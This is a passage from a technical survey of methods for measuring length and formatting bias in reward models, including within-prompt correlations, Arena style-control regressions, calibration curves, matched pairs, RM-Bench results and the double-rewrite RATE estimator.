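Singhal and colleagues drew eight responses to each prompt, calculated the within-prompt correlation between length and reward, and averaged it over prompts. The average correlation was 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack Exchange and 0.67 for the dialogues. Differences in topic and difficulty can't produce these correlations, since all eight responses answer the same prompt. But if longer responses to a prompt tend to be better, quality could still contribute to the correlation, so a within-prompt analysis still needs a quality label.

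*What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (Alam, 2026) shows how misleading pooling can be, using a different kind of measurement, a score computed from a language model's attention heads to locate social bias. Across responses from four prompting conditions, the score's correlation with response length was −0.758. Within the conditions, the correlations were −0.679, −0.277, −0.025 and +0.224. Differences between the conditions clearly inflated the pooled figure, though two of the within-condition values need caution. The +0.224 rests on only 40 responses and could be chance, and the −0.025 comes from a condition in which almost all answers were very short, which would weaken any correlation with length. That condition also lacked overlap. The label for unfairness matched the presence of a social group's name in 59 of 60 responses, so no analysis of those responses could separate the two.

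### Style control in model rankings

The most widely used regressions of this kind adjust public rankings of language models. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced one for votes on Chatbot Arena between models A and B:

log-odds that A wins = θ(A) − θ(B) + γ · z

Each θ is a model's strength, and z is the difference in length between the two answers, divided by their combined length and normalized. Dividing by the combined length makes a gap of 20 tokens count for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. Similar terms cover headers, lists and bold text. The models are then ranked by θ alone. In this ranking, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th place to 11th, and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

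Arena has since added terms for emojis and tone, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a ranking that also adjusts for how long answers take to load. An auditor can adapt the regression to a reward model by replacing the votes with differences in reward. The auditor is then interested in γ itself, which the makers of rankings estimate mostly to adjust their rankings.

In LMSYS's regressions, the coefficient for lists depends heavily on which other variables are included. It was 0.111 when the regression included only formatting, and 0.031 when it also included length. The coefficient for length was 0.249, which means that a one-unit advantage in normalized length turns an even contest into a 56% chance of winning. Voters may mostly have liked that answers with lists were longer. But if using lists leads people to write more, holding length fixed also removes part of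 the effect of lists. The 0.031 is therefore closer to a direct effect of lists and the 0.111 to a total effect, though quality confounds both.

These regressions use the model's strength in place of a quality label, which is coarse because it treats all of a model's answers as equally good. When a model writes a longer and better answer than usual, the regression can attribute the extra votes only to the style terms. LMSYS acknowledges this problem, giving the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and more accurate.

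Dubois and colleagues found that they could cheat their own length adjustment for AlpacaEval. Their regression has terms for the system, the length difference and the difficulty of each instruction. The adjusted win rate is what the regression predicts when the length difference is set to zero. They took a set of poor GPT-4 outputs and cut them to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The short answers lost almost every time, and the regression attributed the losses to length. The win rate was 3.7% before adjustment and 25.9% after it. Shrinking the length coefficient towards zero reduced the adjusted rate to 12.2%. A stratified version, which averaged the win rates for answers longer and shorter than the baseline's, was even easier to cheat. It raised the truncated outputs' win rate by 40.8 percentage points, compared with 8.5 for the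 regression with shrinkage, because a few long answers that had not been cut could determine half of the result.

Adjustment works better for attributes that have no link to quality. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the company added a term in May 2026 for an advantage that voters in one type of contest gave to the model on the left. The site picks the two models at random, so stronger models are presumably no more likely to appear on the left, and the coefficient can measure the advantage without mixing it with quality. Length is not assigned to answers at random, so its coefficient can include some of the effect of quality.

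### The smoothed reward-length curve

A further method uses no quality label. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, assume that each reward is the sum of two parts, a calibrated reward that reflects quality and a bias that depends only on length:

reward = calibrated reward + b(length)

They estimate b by plotting reward against length and fitting a smooth curve. At each length, they fit a straight line to the responses nearest in length, giving the closest ones the most weight, and take the line's height at that length. They then reduce the influence of responses far from the curve and fit again. The bias between two responses is the difference in the curve's height at their lengths, and subtracting it gives the calibrated comparison. Because the curve can bend, it can fit rewards that increase with length only up to a certain point.

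The method needs enough responses at every length and a bias that changes gradually. It also makes the strong assumption that quality is unrelated to length, so that the average calibrated reward is the same for long and short responses. If this assumption fails, the curve shows only the association between length and reward. The worked example has only two lengths, and the curve is at 0.4 for short responses and 2.1 for long ones. The method would treat the whole difference of 1.7 as bias. Subtracting 1.7 from the reward of every long response would turn a true effect of +0.5 into −1.2, so the calibrated reward model would penalize length more than twice as strongly as the original rewarded it.

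Huang and colleagues tested the method on 33 reward models with RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 pairs of better and worse responses. The average size of the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.293 to 0.023. This confirms that the curve fitted well, but not that it measured bias, because subtracting the average reward at each length would flatten the relationship in any dataset. In the worked example, the correlation would also drop to zero, but the result would be badly wrong.

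The calibrated models also chose the better response more often, by 2.9 points on average. This result is more informative, but RewardBench favors any method that penalizes length. Always picking the shorter response is right 60% of the time on the whole benchmark and 90% of the time on one of its hardest subsets. Quality is therefore correlated with length there, in the opposite direction from the worked example. Consistent with this, Huang and colleagues found that subtracting 1.4 times the curve worked slightly better than subtracting the curve itself, with an average gain of 3.1 points. They propose this multiplier as a setting for users who know how length and quality are related in their data, but the method was meant to work without that information.

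RM-Bench, another benchmark, gives a more balanced test. As Wang and colleagues describe it, each right and wrong answer comes in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. In the Easy comparisons the right answer has the more elaborate style, and in the Hard ones the wrong answer does. A reward model that ignored style should do about equally well on both. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* reports what happened when its authors applied the curve method to two reward models:

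| Reward model | Easy, before | Easy, after | Hard, before | Hard, after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GRM | 86.7% | 69.5% | 45.7% | 67.0% |
| FsfairX | 88.4% | 59.6% | 49.8% | 80.1% |

The correction was about the right size for GRM but much too large for FsfairX, which was then more accurate when the correct answer was the plainer one than when it was the more elaborate one. FsfairX's accuracy on pairs with matching styles fell only slightly, from 75.7% to 74.1%, so the subtraction mostly replaced a preference for elaborate answers with a preference for plain ones.

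Confounding with correctness probably doesn't explain the overshoot, because right and wrong answers in RM-Bench come in the same three styles. Differences between prompts are a more likely cause, because a curve fitted to the whole benchmark combines questions about code, mathematics, chat and safety, whose answers may differ in typical length and reward. Fitting the curve after subtracting each prompt's average length and reward would test this.

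## Matched pairs with quality held equal

With matched pairs, an auditor makes sure from the start that the long and the short response are equally good, instead of adjusting for quality afterwards. The auditor scores both, subtracts one reward from the other, and averages the differences over n pairs:

estimate = (1/n) Σ [r(xᵢ, long responseᵢ) − r(xᵢ, short responseᵢ)]

In the worked example, every matched pair gives the correct answer, 0.5, because length adds the same amount to every reward. With a real reward model, the effect of length may vary across responses, and then the choice of pairs determines which average effect is estimated. Matching every long response to a short one estimates the ATT, and matching every short response to a long one estimates the ATU.

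Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the prompt can't confound the comparison. Pairing also makes the estimate more precise, because any tendency to score some prompts higher than others cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Suppose rewards have a standard deviation of 3 across prompts, but differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 1. Then 400 pairs give a standard error of 0.05, while comparing 400 long responses with 400 short responses to other prompts would give 0.21.

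### Finding and building pairs

*RM-BENCH* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example of how pairs can separate length from correctness. The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave a score of 4.48 to a one-sentence answer that correctly described Schrödinger's cat as an illustration of quantum superposition. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the answer wrong but lowered the reward by only 0.01, to 4.47. Adding a closing clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raised its reward by 0.19, to 4.66. One example can't establish a tendency, and the clause adds a little content as well as length.

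For questions with checkable answers, an auditor can draw many responses from one language model, check them with an answer key or software tests, and pair those that are equally correct. Using a single model matters because a reward model can tell different models' responses apart by their writing style. Benchmarks often allow this by taking the better response from a strong model and the worse one from a weak model.

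In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2025) built pairs by editing existing responses. They took 50,000 comparisons in which the preferred response was longer and had GPT-4o-mini produce two kinds of variant. Some variants changed the length but kept the content, for instance by adding filler or cutting redundant sentences. Others changed the content at the same length, for instance by removing details or substituting information. This gave them about 945,000 new pairs.

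Such matching can be approximate, as the checks by Kim and colleagues show. They sorted responses into five length bins and treated two responses in the same bin as equally long, although the top bin has no upper limit. To check the content, they used a classifier trained to detect changes in meaning. It rejected only about 1% of the pairs, so either GPT-4o-mini followed its instructions almost perfectly or the classifier missed subtle changes. The permitted edits also included formatting changes, so some pairs meant to isolate length may differ in format too.

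Kim and colleagues then measured how often changing a response's length reversed a reward model's choice between two responses. They classified a comparison as length-biased if more than half of the rewritten versions reversed the choice, and 47.43% of 49,861 comparisons met this test. This percentage is hard to interpret as a sensitivity to length because it also depends on how close the original scores were. A rewrite with an effect of 0.2 can overturn a lead of 0.1 but not a lead of 2. Rewriting can also reverse close choices for reasons unrelated to length. Even a scorer that assigned rewards at random would reverse a third of its choices, on average, when a new version replaced one of the two responses. Requiring more than half of the versions to reverse the choice helps, but the average change in reward would be easier to interpret.

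### What equal correctness leaves unmatched

Two equally correct answers can still differ in quality. Hu and colleagues divide what judges respond to into desirability, which includes correctness and doesn't depend on length, and information mass, which does. Matching on correctness doesn't equalize information mass. A longer correct solution may explain a step that the shorter one skips, in which case the pair overstates the reward for length alone. It may also be longer because the model made a mistake and started again, in which case the pair understates it.

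Most questions people ask chatbots have no answer key, so someone has to judge whether two responses are equally good. Matching then has the same weaknesses as stratification. Random errors in the judgments leave some of the effect of quality in the estimate, and a judge's preference for long answers hides some of the effect of length.

Verification also restricts which questions can be used. A model can supply both a correct and an incorrect answer only if it sometimes gets the question right and sometimes gets it wrong. This excludes the easiest and hardest questions, and the effect of length on the remaining ones may not be typical.

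### RM-Bench

RM-Bench, the benchmark on which the smoothed reward-length curve overcorrected FsfairX, contains answers whose correctness has been checked and whose style is deliberately varied. It has 1,327 prompts in four domains. For mathematics and code, Liu, Yao and colleagues had GPT-4o answer each question several times, checked the answers against answer keys and software tests, and kept one correct and one incorrect answer. For chat, GPT-4o wrote a correct answer, then inserted factual errors into it in response to a jailbreak prompt. Human annotators confirmed that the first version was right and the second wrong.

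Some safety prompts are harmful requests, which the correct response refuses and the wrong one fulfills. Others only sound harmful, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game, and the wrong response refuses them. An uncensored Llama model wrote the harmful responses, so the two responses in those pairs differ in author as well as in safety.

GPT-4o's answers were usually detailed and full of Markdown, the markup for headings, lists and bold text. The researchers had it remove the Markdown without changing the content, and then summarize the plain version. Every correct and every wrong answer therefore exists in three styles. The correct answers had these average lengths, in tokens:

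| Domain | Prompts | Short | Detailed | Detailed with Markdown |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Chat | 129 | 40 | 351 | 423 |
| Safety | 441 | 25 | 172 | 385 |
| Mathematics | 529 | 319 | 500 | 720 |
| Code | 228 | 503 | 628 | 664 |

A 40-token chat answer cannot contain everything in a 351-token one, so the step from short to detailed changes the amount of information along with the length. The resulting difference in score is closer to a total effect of length than to a direct one. The step meant to change only formatting probably changed the content too. Safety answers lost more than half of their tokens when GPT-4o removed the Markdown, and the symbols alone are unlikely to account for that many.

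For each prompt, the reward model compares every version of the correct answer with every version of the wrong one, which makes nine comparisons:

| Style of correct answer | Wrong: short | Wrong: detailed | Wrong: detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Detailed with Markdown | Easy | Easy | Normal |

Hard accuracy is the share of Hard comparisons that the reward model gets right. It depends on the reward for correctness as well as the reward for style. Let q be how much more reward the correct answer gets than the incorrect one when their styles match, and let s be the extra reward for the more elaborate style. The reward model gets an Easy comparison right if q + s > 0 and a Hard one right if q − s > 0. If two reward models both have s = 1, but q is always 1.5 for one and 0.5 for the other, their Hard accuracies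 are 100% and 0%, even though they are equally sensitive to style.

In the original 2024 tests, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the best overall score, with 89.0% on Easy, 74.7% on Normal and 46.6% on Hard comparisons. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct had the highest Hard accuracy among the top 20 models, at 69.4%, but it scored only 57.5% on Easy comparisons, so part of its success on the Hard ones came from a preference for plain answers.

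*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) later tested five public reward models, including two from the original top 20, and found similar results, with Hard accuracies between 44.6% and 60.0% and an average of 52.5%. Accuracy varied widely by domain: 84.7% for safety, 40.9% for mathematics, 32.4% for code and 26.1% for chat. Harmful answers are probably easy to recognize in any style. In chat, the correct short answer is paired with a wrong one that is roughly ten times as long and may contain a lot of accurate information besides the error, so the low score may partly reflect a preference for information.

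The same data allow a more direct estimate of sensitivity, using comparisons that the grid leaves out. For each prompt, an auditor can subtract the short correct answer's reward from the detailed correct answer's reward, then do the same for the wrong answers. Averaging these differences gives the effect of detail in units of reward. Unlike Hard accuracy, this estimate doesn't depend on how well the reward model detects errors.

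### Long correct answers in grade-school mathematics

For the length experiment in *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempt each grade-school math problem in the GSM8K dataset 100 times. They kept one correct and one incorrect answer to each problem, averaging 171 and 184 words respectively. The same model then made the correct answers more verbose, raising their average length to 477 words.

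They compared both correct versions with the same incorrect answer:

length gap = P(verbose correct beats incorrect) − P(concise correct beats incorrect)

The same incorrect answer appears in both terms, so a gap can come only from differences between the two correct versions. A positive gap means the reward model favors verbosity, and a negative gap means it penalizes verbosity.

The older DeBERTa-based model had a positive gap. Several of the four newer models, which their developers had trained on data curated to remove a preference for long responses, had a negative one. These models sometimes gave an incorrect answer of ordinary length a higher reward than a long correct one. Fein and colleagues accept that a reward model may be sensitive to length, as long as verbosity alone does not make it choose a wrong answer. By that standard, these models had overcorrected. In *Beyond Excess and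 Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues similarly describe how earlier corrections for length bias lowered accuracy by ignoring the legitimate influence of length on people's preferences.

An auditor who looked only at correlations could have missed the overcorrection and adjusted the rewards in the wrong direction. One of the newer models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, penalized verbosity in the mathematics test, but on RewardBench 2, a general benchmark, the rank correlation between its rewards and response length was +0.27. The two results come from different prompts, and the correlation pools many kinds of prompts, so confounding by quality may not be the only reason they disagree.

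The result applies most clearly to questions like these. The answer to a child's word problem rarely needs 477 words, so a modest penalty for verbosity is reasonable. The same reward models might treat a long essay differently. The verbose versions also need to be checked for errors, because if a small language model makes an arithmetic mistake while expanding a correct solution, the expanded version deserves a lower reward.

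### Pairs matched on length

Matching can also hold length equal while the content varies, to test whether length explains an apparent preference for something else. Ghazaryan and Dönmez needed this control in their work on stereotypes, which used StereoSet, a dataset that gives several possible next sentences for a short context, including a stereotypical one and an unrelated one. Four of the five leading reward models they analyzed scored the stereotypical sentence above the unrelated one in 87–95% of pairs. The stereotypical sentence fits the context, which could explain the preference, but it was also longer, averaging 8.4 words compared with 6.6.

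The researchers replaced each unrelated sentence with one from elsewhere in the dataset that had the same or nearly the same number of words as the stereotypical sentence. The direction of preference stayed the same for all five reward models. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B scored the stereotypical sentence higher in 90% of pairs, up from 87%. InternLM2-7B-Reward, the only model that favored unrelated sentences, scored them higher in 58% of pairs, up from 56%. A regression that adjusted for length also left the results almost unchanged, so length does not explain the preferences. They may have become slightly stronger because the replacement sentences came from other contexts and fitted even less well.

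A matched pair can easily contain an unplanned difference, as happened in another of their tests. The two sentences in each pair were supposed to differ only in a pronoun, but in 34 of 240 pairs, changing "she" to "they" also changed "was" to "were". Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B favored the "they" version in 76% of those pairs and 54% of the others, so the overall result partly reflected the change of verb.

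Numerical noise also matters when two responses are nearly identical. Ghazaryan and Dönmez rescored the same texts with a different batch size, which should not affect the scores, and between 2% and 20% of the pronoun comparisons changed outcome. An auditor can repeat the scoring in this way to learn how small a difference is worth interpreting.

### Pairs in which people preferred the plainer answer

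Some benchmarks consist entirely of conflict pairs, in which people preferred the plainer answer. Liu, Miao and colleagues built one, Arena-StyleConflict, from 140,000 human votes collected by Arena. They kept pairs in which the voter chose the shorter answer and the other answer was at least 1.3 times as long, with at least as much Markdown. They did not rewrite any answers, so all 1,000 pairs in the final set contain answers that language models gave to real users.

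The five reward models agreed with the voters in only 20.3% to 50.7% of these pairs, averaging 32.8%. They often favored a longer or more heavily formatted answer that a person had rejected. Because the pairs were selected by the outcome of the vote, these figures don't measure how much length or formatting adds to the reward on average.

A calculation shows how much this selection can matter. Suppose the longer answer is better in 70 of 100 pairs, and voters identify the better answer 80% of the time. They will choose the shorter answer in 38 pairs: 24 in which it is better and 14 in which they are mistaken. A reward model that always picked the better answer, regardless of length, would agree with voters in 24 of those 38 pairs, or 63%. It would agree with them in 56 of the 62 pairs where they chose the longer answer, or 90%. Comparing the two percentages would make this reward model look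 biased toward length.

The models' average of 32.8% is well below 63%, so voting errors of this size would not explain it. But a low score has more than one possible cause. A reward model that could not judge the answers and had learned only that longer ones are usually better would score 0% on the conflict pairs, but it would still match the voters' choice in 62% of all pairs.

The ranking of reward models also depends on how researchers obtain the conflict pairs. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B had the highest Hard accuracy of the five on RM-Bench, at 60.0%, but the second lowest score on Arena-StyleConflict, at 22.9%. RM-Bench includes every correct and every wrong answer in all three styles, so its Hard pairs do not depend on a vote for the plainer answer. The two benchmarks also differ in their prompts and in what counts as the better answer, so neither score can substitute for the other.

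Conflict pairs are especially misleading as a test of whether a correction has worked. A rule that always chose the shorter answer would score 100% on any set in which the shorter answer always wins, so a correction can raise the score just by penalizing length. Kim and colleagues ran a similar test on votes in which people preferred an answer at least two length bins shorter. Retraining on their edited pairs raised one reward model's accuracy on this test from 24.9% to 49.3%. The retrained model may well have lost its preference for long answers, but its average accuracy on RewardBench was 50.6%, and random guessing would score about as well on both tests.

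## Rewriting responses with a language model

Matched pairs take a lot of work because someone has to find two responses and check that they are equally good. A language model can instead create the second response by rewriting the first. If an auditor tells it to lengthen an answer and change nothing else, the new version should have the same facts and mistakes as the old one, so nobody has to measure quality. Rewriting works on prompts that have no answer key and on attributes, such as tone, that are hard to edit by rule. It also helps when a lack of overlap would prevent stratification from working. For example, if a dataset has no long bad answers, the model can produce some.

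### The single rewrite

The auditor labels each response as long or short, has a language model write the opposite version, scores both versions with the reward model, and subtracts the short version's reward from the long version's. Let Re(y, 1) be response y after lengthening and Re(y, 0) the same response after shortening. The difference for a prompt x is then

R(x, y) − R(x, Re(y, 0)) if the original is long

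R(x, Re(y, 1)) − R(x, y) if the original is short

The average over the long originals estimates the ATT, and the average over the short ones estimates the ATU.

Reber and colleagues told GPT-4o to make each answer longer or shorter "but change *nothing* else". Some answers in their data were phrased as questions, and GPT-4o often answered these instead of rewriting them, so the researchers added a sentence forbidding this. They recommend several rounds of reading the rewrites and revising the instruction.

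A reader can tell fairly well whether a rewrite changed the length of a response, but can easily miss small, unrequested edits. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses rewrites to train reward models and describes them as imperfect approximations of ideal counterfactual texts, which it calls intractable.

GPT-4o tends to correct typos and improve formatting whatever the instruction. These are typical off-target changes, and a reward model may well score a response higher for them. Suppose the rewriter in the worked example polishes every text, which adds 0.3 to the reward, while the true effect of length is still 0.5. Lengthening a short response then raises its reward by 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, but shortening a long response lowers its reward by only 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. An auditor would therefore estimate the effect of length as 0.8 from lengthening alone or 0.2 from shortening alone.

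The two errors cancel in the ATE only when half of the responses are long, which gives the correct estimate of 0.5. If 80% of the responses are long, the estimate is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, and if 20% are long, it is 0.68. Even with equal numbers, some error would remain if the short responses had more typos to begin with, because polishing would help them more than the long ones.

### Rewriting twice

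RATE, short for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators, is the method that Reber and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025. It replaces the original response in the comparison with a second rewrite:

1. Label each original response as long or short.
2. Have the language model rewrite it to the opposite length.
3. Have the language model rewrite the result back to the original length.
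4. Score the two rewrites, and subtract the short one's reward from the long one's.
5. Average these differences over the long originals for the ATT and over the short originals for the ATU.

In symbols, with n₁ long originals, n₀ short ones and n in total:

ATT estimate = (1/n₁) Σ [R(x, Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(x, Re(y, 0))], summed over the long originals

ATU estimate = (1/n₀) Σ [R(x, Re(y, 1)) − R(x, Re(Re(y, 1), 0))], summed over the short originals

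ATE estimate = (n₁/n) · ATT estimate + (n₀/n) · ATU estimate

The original's own reward appears nowhere in these formulas. Both of the texts that the auditor compares have been through the rewriter, so both have the polish, and subtracting one reward from the other removes it:

| Original response | Its reward | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Single-rewrite estimate | Double-rewrite estimate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
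| Good and long | 2.5 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Good and short | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Bad and long | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Bad and short | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

In one example from Reber and colleagues, the second rewrite reverses the apparent effect of length. The original answer, about 70 words on why people shake their limbs after stretching, has a garbled clause in the middle, and the reward model ArmoRM gave it 0.113. GPT-4o's longer version, at about 115 words, repaired the clause and scored 0.127, so length appears to help when this version is compared with the original. But when GPT-4o shortened that version to about 55 words, the score rose again, to 0.138. Measured between the two rewrites, length lowered this answer's score by 0.011.

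The paper also prints eight randomly chosen answers from ELI5, a dataset of long explanations for lay readers, with ArmoRM's scores at each stage. For the four short originals, the single rewrite gives an average length effect of 0.029 and the double rewrite 0.004. For the four long originals, the figures are 0.009 and 0.000. Eight answers are far too few for an estimate, but as in the table, lengthening gives a larger single-rewrite effect than shortening.

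The second rewrite also provides a check on the rewriter. After GPT-4o shortens a long response and then lengthens it, the result should match the original, so any difference in their rewards comes from off-target changes. In the worked example this difference is 0.3. Reber and colleagues compared ArmoRM's rewards for chatbot responses before and after GPT-4o rewrote them twice for sentiment, and found that the distribution had visibly shifted.

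All this is cheap. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice with GPT-4o cost them roughly $60, or about an eighth of a cent per rewrite.

### Why the errors cancel

The argument for RATE first divides the features of a response into three parts. W is the attribute under study. Z is everything that rewriting doesn't change, such as the topic and the language. ξ (xi) is everything else that rewriting might change, such as typos and formatting. The proof requires two assumptions.

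The first assumption is that off-target changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. The ξ of the rewritten text must come from the same probability distribution whether GPT-4o lengthens or shortens the original. The rewriter could correct typos in only half of the texts, for example, as long as it did so equally often when lengthening and when shortening. The formal version also requires the new ξ to be independent of the old one, so a second rewrite must leave a text in the same condition, on average, as the first did. A rewriter that added 0.3 of polish on every pass would violate this requirement.

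The second assumption is that off-target changes add to the reward separately from everything else:

R = f(W, Z) + g(ξ)

Both f and g may also depend on the prompt. Since f can take any form, length may, for example, be worth more in a good answer than in a bad one. The formula only rules out interactions with the features that rewriting changes, such as correcting typos being worth more in a long answer than in a short one.

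Now take a long original, with W = 1. Let ξ₁ be the off-target features after the first rewrite and ξ₂ those after the second. The first rewrite is short and the second is long, so their rewards are

first rewrite: f(0, Z) + g(ξ₁)

second rewrite: f(1, Z) + g(ξ₂)

and the difference between them is

f(1, Z) − f(0, Z) + g(ξ₂) − g(ξ₁)

The first assumption implies that ξ₁ and ξ₂ have the same distribution, so the g(ξ₁) and g(ξ₂) terms cancel in expectation. The remaining difference, f(1, Z) − f(0, Z), is the change in reward when only the length changes. Averaging it over the long originals gives the ATT. The same steps give the ATU for short originals, and the weighted average of the two gives the ATE. If the rewards are also bounded and the responses are independent draws from one population, the random error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the sample size n grows.

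Comparing an original response with a single rewrite does not cancel the effects of off-target features. If a long original has off-target features ξ₀ and its rewrite has ξ₁, the difference in reward still includes g(ξ₀) − g(ξ₁). This term has no reason to average to zero, since a person's typos and a language model's polish can affect the reward differently.

Reber and colleagues present this theorem's assumptions as sufficient conditions, so the proof shows only that imperfect rewrites can give a correct answer in some circumstances. Experiments are needed to find out whether the rewrites do so in practice.

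### Tests with known answers

In their first experiment, Reber and colleagues tested whether starting a film review with a vowel changes a reward model's score, which it should barely do. They took reviews from IMDB and added typos only to those that started with a vowel, so that the attribute correlated with typos. They then scored the reviews with the reward model FsfairX.

The misspelled review that FsfairX scored at −7.6, and at −5.6 after correction, comes from this experiment. The researchers asked GPT-4o only to make the review start with a consonant, but it also fixed the spelling. When GPT-4o rewrote the review again to start with a vowel, the score stayed at −5.6. For this review, the estimated effect of starting with a vowel is therefore −2.0 with the single rewrite and zero with the double rewrite. Over the whole dataset, the plain comparison and the single rewrite both gave effects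 that became more negative as the researchers added more typos, while RATE's estimate stayed near zero.

In another review, GPT-4o corrected only the opening sentence, which it had to rearrange, and left the typos in the rest. ArmoRM scored the three versions at 0.0520, 0.0618 and 0.0620. The single-rewrite comparison again attributes a score reduction of 0.0098 to the vowel. The double-rewrite comparison gives a difference of 0.0002, because both rewrites contain the remaining typos.

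In the second experiment, which tested length, the researchers replaced the reward model with DistilBERT, a small language model trained to classify text as positive or negative. Its classifications should depend little on length. The researchers drew samples of IMDB reviews in which length and sentiment were increasingly correlated. In the first sample, half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones were long, while in the last, all the positive reviews were long and all the negative ones were short. The paper gives the sample size as 9,374, although the counts in its appendix, which exclude texts too long for the classifier, add up to 9,148.

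The plain comparison's estimate rose closely with the strength of the link between length and sentiment. Both rewrite methods gave estimates near zero, but the single-rewrite estimate drifted downwards as the link became stronger, while RATE's did not. This drift occurred even though every sample had equal numbers of long and short reviews. It would arise if rewriting made a review's sentiment slightly easier to detect, which raises the scores of positive reviews and lowers those of negative ones. These errors cancel when a sample has equal numbers of all four combinations of length and sentiment, but they all push the estimate down when every long review is positive and every short one negative. Stratifying by sentiment would have been impossible in that last sample, because no long and short reviews shared a sentiment.

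A third experiment measured the effect of helpfulness on ArmoRM's rewards, using 5,148 responses from HelpSteer, a dataset with human ratings of several attributes. The researchers varied the sampling to make helpfulness and complexity more strongly correlated. The true effect is unknown, but it should be positive and should not depend on the sampling. The plain estimate grew as the correlation increased, while both rewrite estimates stayed nearly constant, and RATE's varied less. This is a weaker test than the others because an estimator that was always too high by the same amount would also pass it.

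Together the experiments are good evidence that RATE removes confounding and that the second rewrite is worthwhile, but they are less informative about the first assumption. GPT-4o's unwanted typo corrections are much the same whichever letter it is asked for, so the vowel experiment suits the method. Lengthening and shortening differ more from each other as tasks, and many side effects that would change a reward model's score probably have little effect on DistilBERT's.

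### Length effects in real reward models

Reber and colleagues then applied RATE to several reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench, using IMDB, ELI5 and HelpSteer. They measured the effects of length, complexity, helpfulness and sentiment as Cohen's d. For every reward model, the plain comparison gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness. It gave smaller effects for sentiment, so confounding had hidden part of sentiment's effect.

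They conclude that "length bias" may be mainly an artifact of plain comparisons. This is a reasonable reading of their own results, but some of the gap between RATE's figure and the plain comparison exists because they measure different things. GPT-4o had instructions to change only the length, so RATE's figure is closer to a direct effect, while the plain comparison also includes the effect of the information that long answers usually contain. Later results with other reward models also suggest that the effect of length is often small but not zero. For example, Bharadwaj and colleagues found a 60.1% preference for longer versions with double rewrites. They always added the attribute first and then removed it, which corresponds to the ATU half of the algorithm.

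The choice of method also affects how successful a correction looks. The Korean company NCSOFT built a reward model to reduce several of FsfairX's biases, including its preference for length. The plain comparison makes the improvement on length look larger than RATE does. If much of FsfairX's apparent length bias was confounding, there was less to correct. According to Reber and colleagues, the newer model may also have accidentally started to penalize other attributes, such as complexity. A developer who relied on the plain comparison could have overestimated the improvement and missed any new penalties.

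### A sensitivity score for each example

RATE's estimates are averages over a dataset. Other researchers have used edited responses to test how much a particular comparison depends on an attribute. In *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024) took pairs of responses that a reward model had already ranked and had GPT-4o rewrite each response along 15 attributes, including verbosity, assertiveness and correctness, to make the winner worse or the loser better. They then counted how often the rewrites reversed the ranking.

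In one check, the reversal rates were consistent with the models' training. Only one of the three reward models had trained on a harmlessness dataset, and on comparisons from that dataset, its rankings depended more on harm-related attributes than the other two models' rankings did. But each response was rewritten only once, so the rates include the effects of off-target changes. Like those of Kim and colleagues, they also partly reflect how close the original rewards were. Asking for a worse or better response also deliberately changes quality, so the rates don't estimate how much a surface attribute alone affects the reward.

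Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, turn the same idea into a training method. For each pair in the training data, they make several versions of the chosen response with plainer formatting, less padding or a more neutral tone. Let m be the chosen response's lead over the rejected one in reward, and m′ its lead after such an edit. The pair's sensitivity score is

s = average of |m − m′| + μ · (share of edited versions with m′ < 0)

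where μ sets an extra penalty for edits that reverse the ranking. The pair then counts in training with weight

w = max(0.1, 1 − s)

so a pair whose ranking rests on presentation has less influence on the reward model, though never less than a tenth of the normal amount.

Liu and colleagues create these versions with rules that strip Markdown or delete filler phrases, which avoids the polish a language model would add. They discard any result that shares too few words with the original or, in mathematics and code, loses a number. The score also differs from RATE's effect. Because the rejected response stays the same, m − m′ is the change in the chosen response's reward, and taking its absolute value discards the sign. A reward model that lowers the reward for bold text therefore gets the same score as one that raises it by the same amount, and random errors add to the average instead of canceling.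 The score also depends on the scale of the rewards, so many pairs would fall to the minimum weight on a reward model with large rewards.

It nevertheless seems to work as a training signal. The researchers trained reward models based on Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, each with and without the weights. With the weights, Hard accuracy on RM-Bench rose from 41.3% to 50.0% for the smaller model and from 49.8% to 54.4% for the larger one, while Easy accuracy hardly changed. The smaller model also improved from 74.4% to 78.2% on Normal comparisons, where the styles match, so some of its gain on Hard comparisons probably came from recognizing errors better, not from being less sensitive to style.

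The scores have to be updated during training. When Liu and colleagues calculated them only once, before training, Hard accuracy fell to 38.5%, lower than with ordinary training. A reward model that hasn't yet learned to rank responses can't be used to identify the pairs that will later make it rely on formatting. Recalculating the scores throughout training increased the computation by 12–13%.

### Searching for unknown biases

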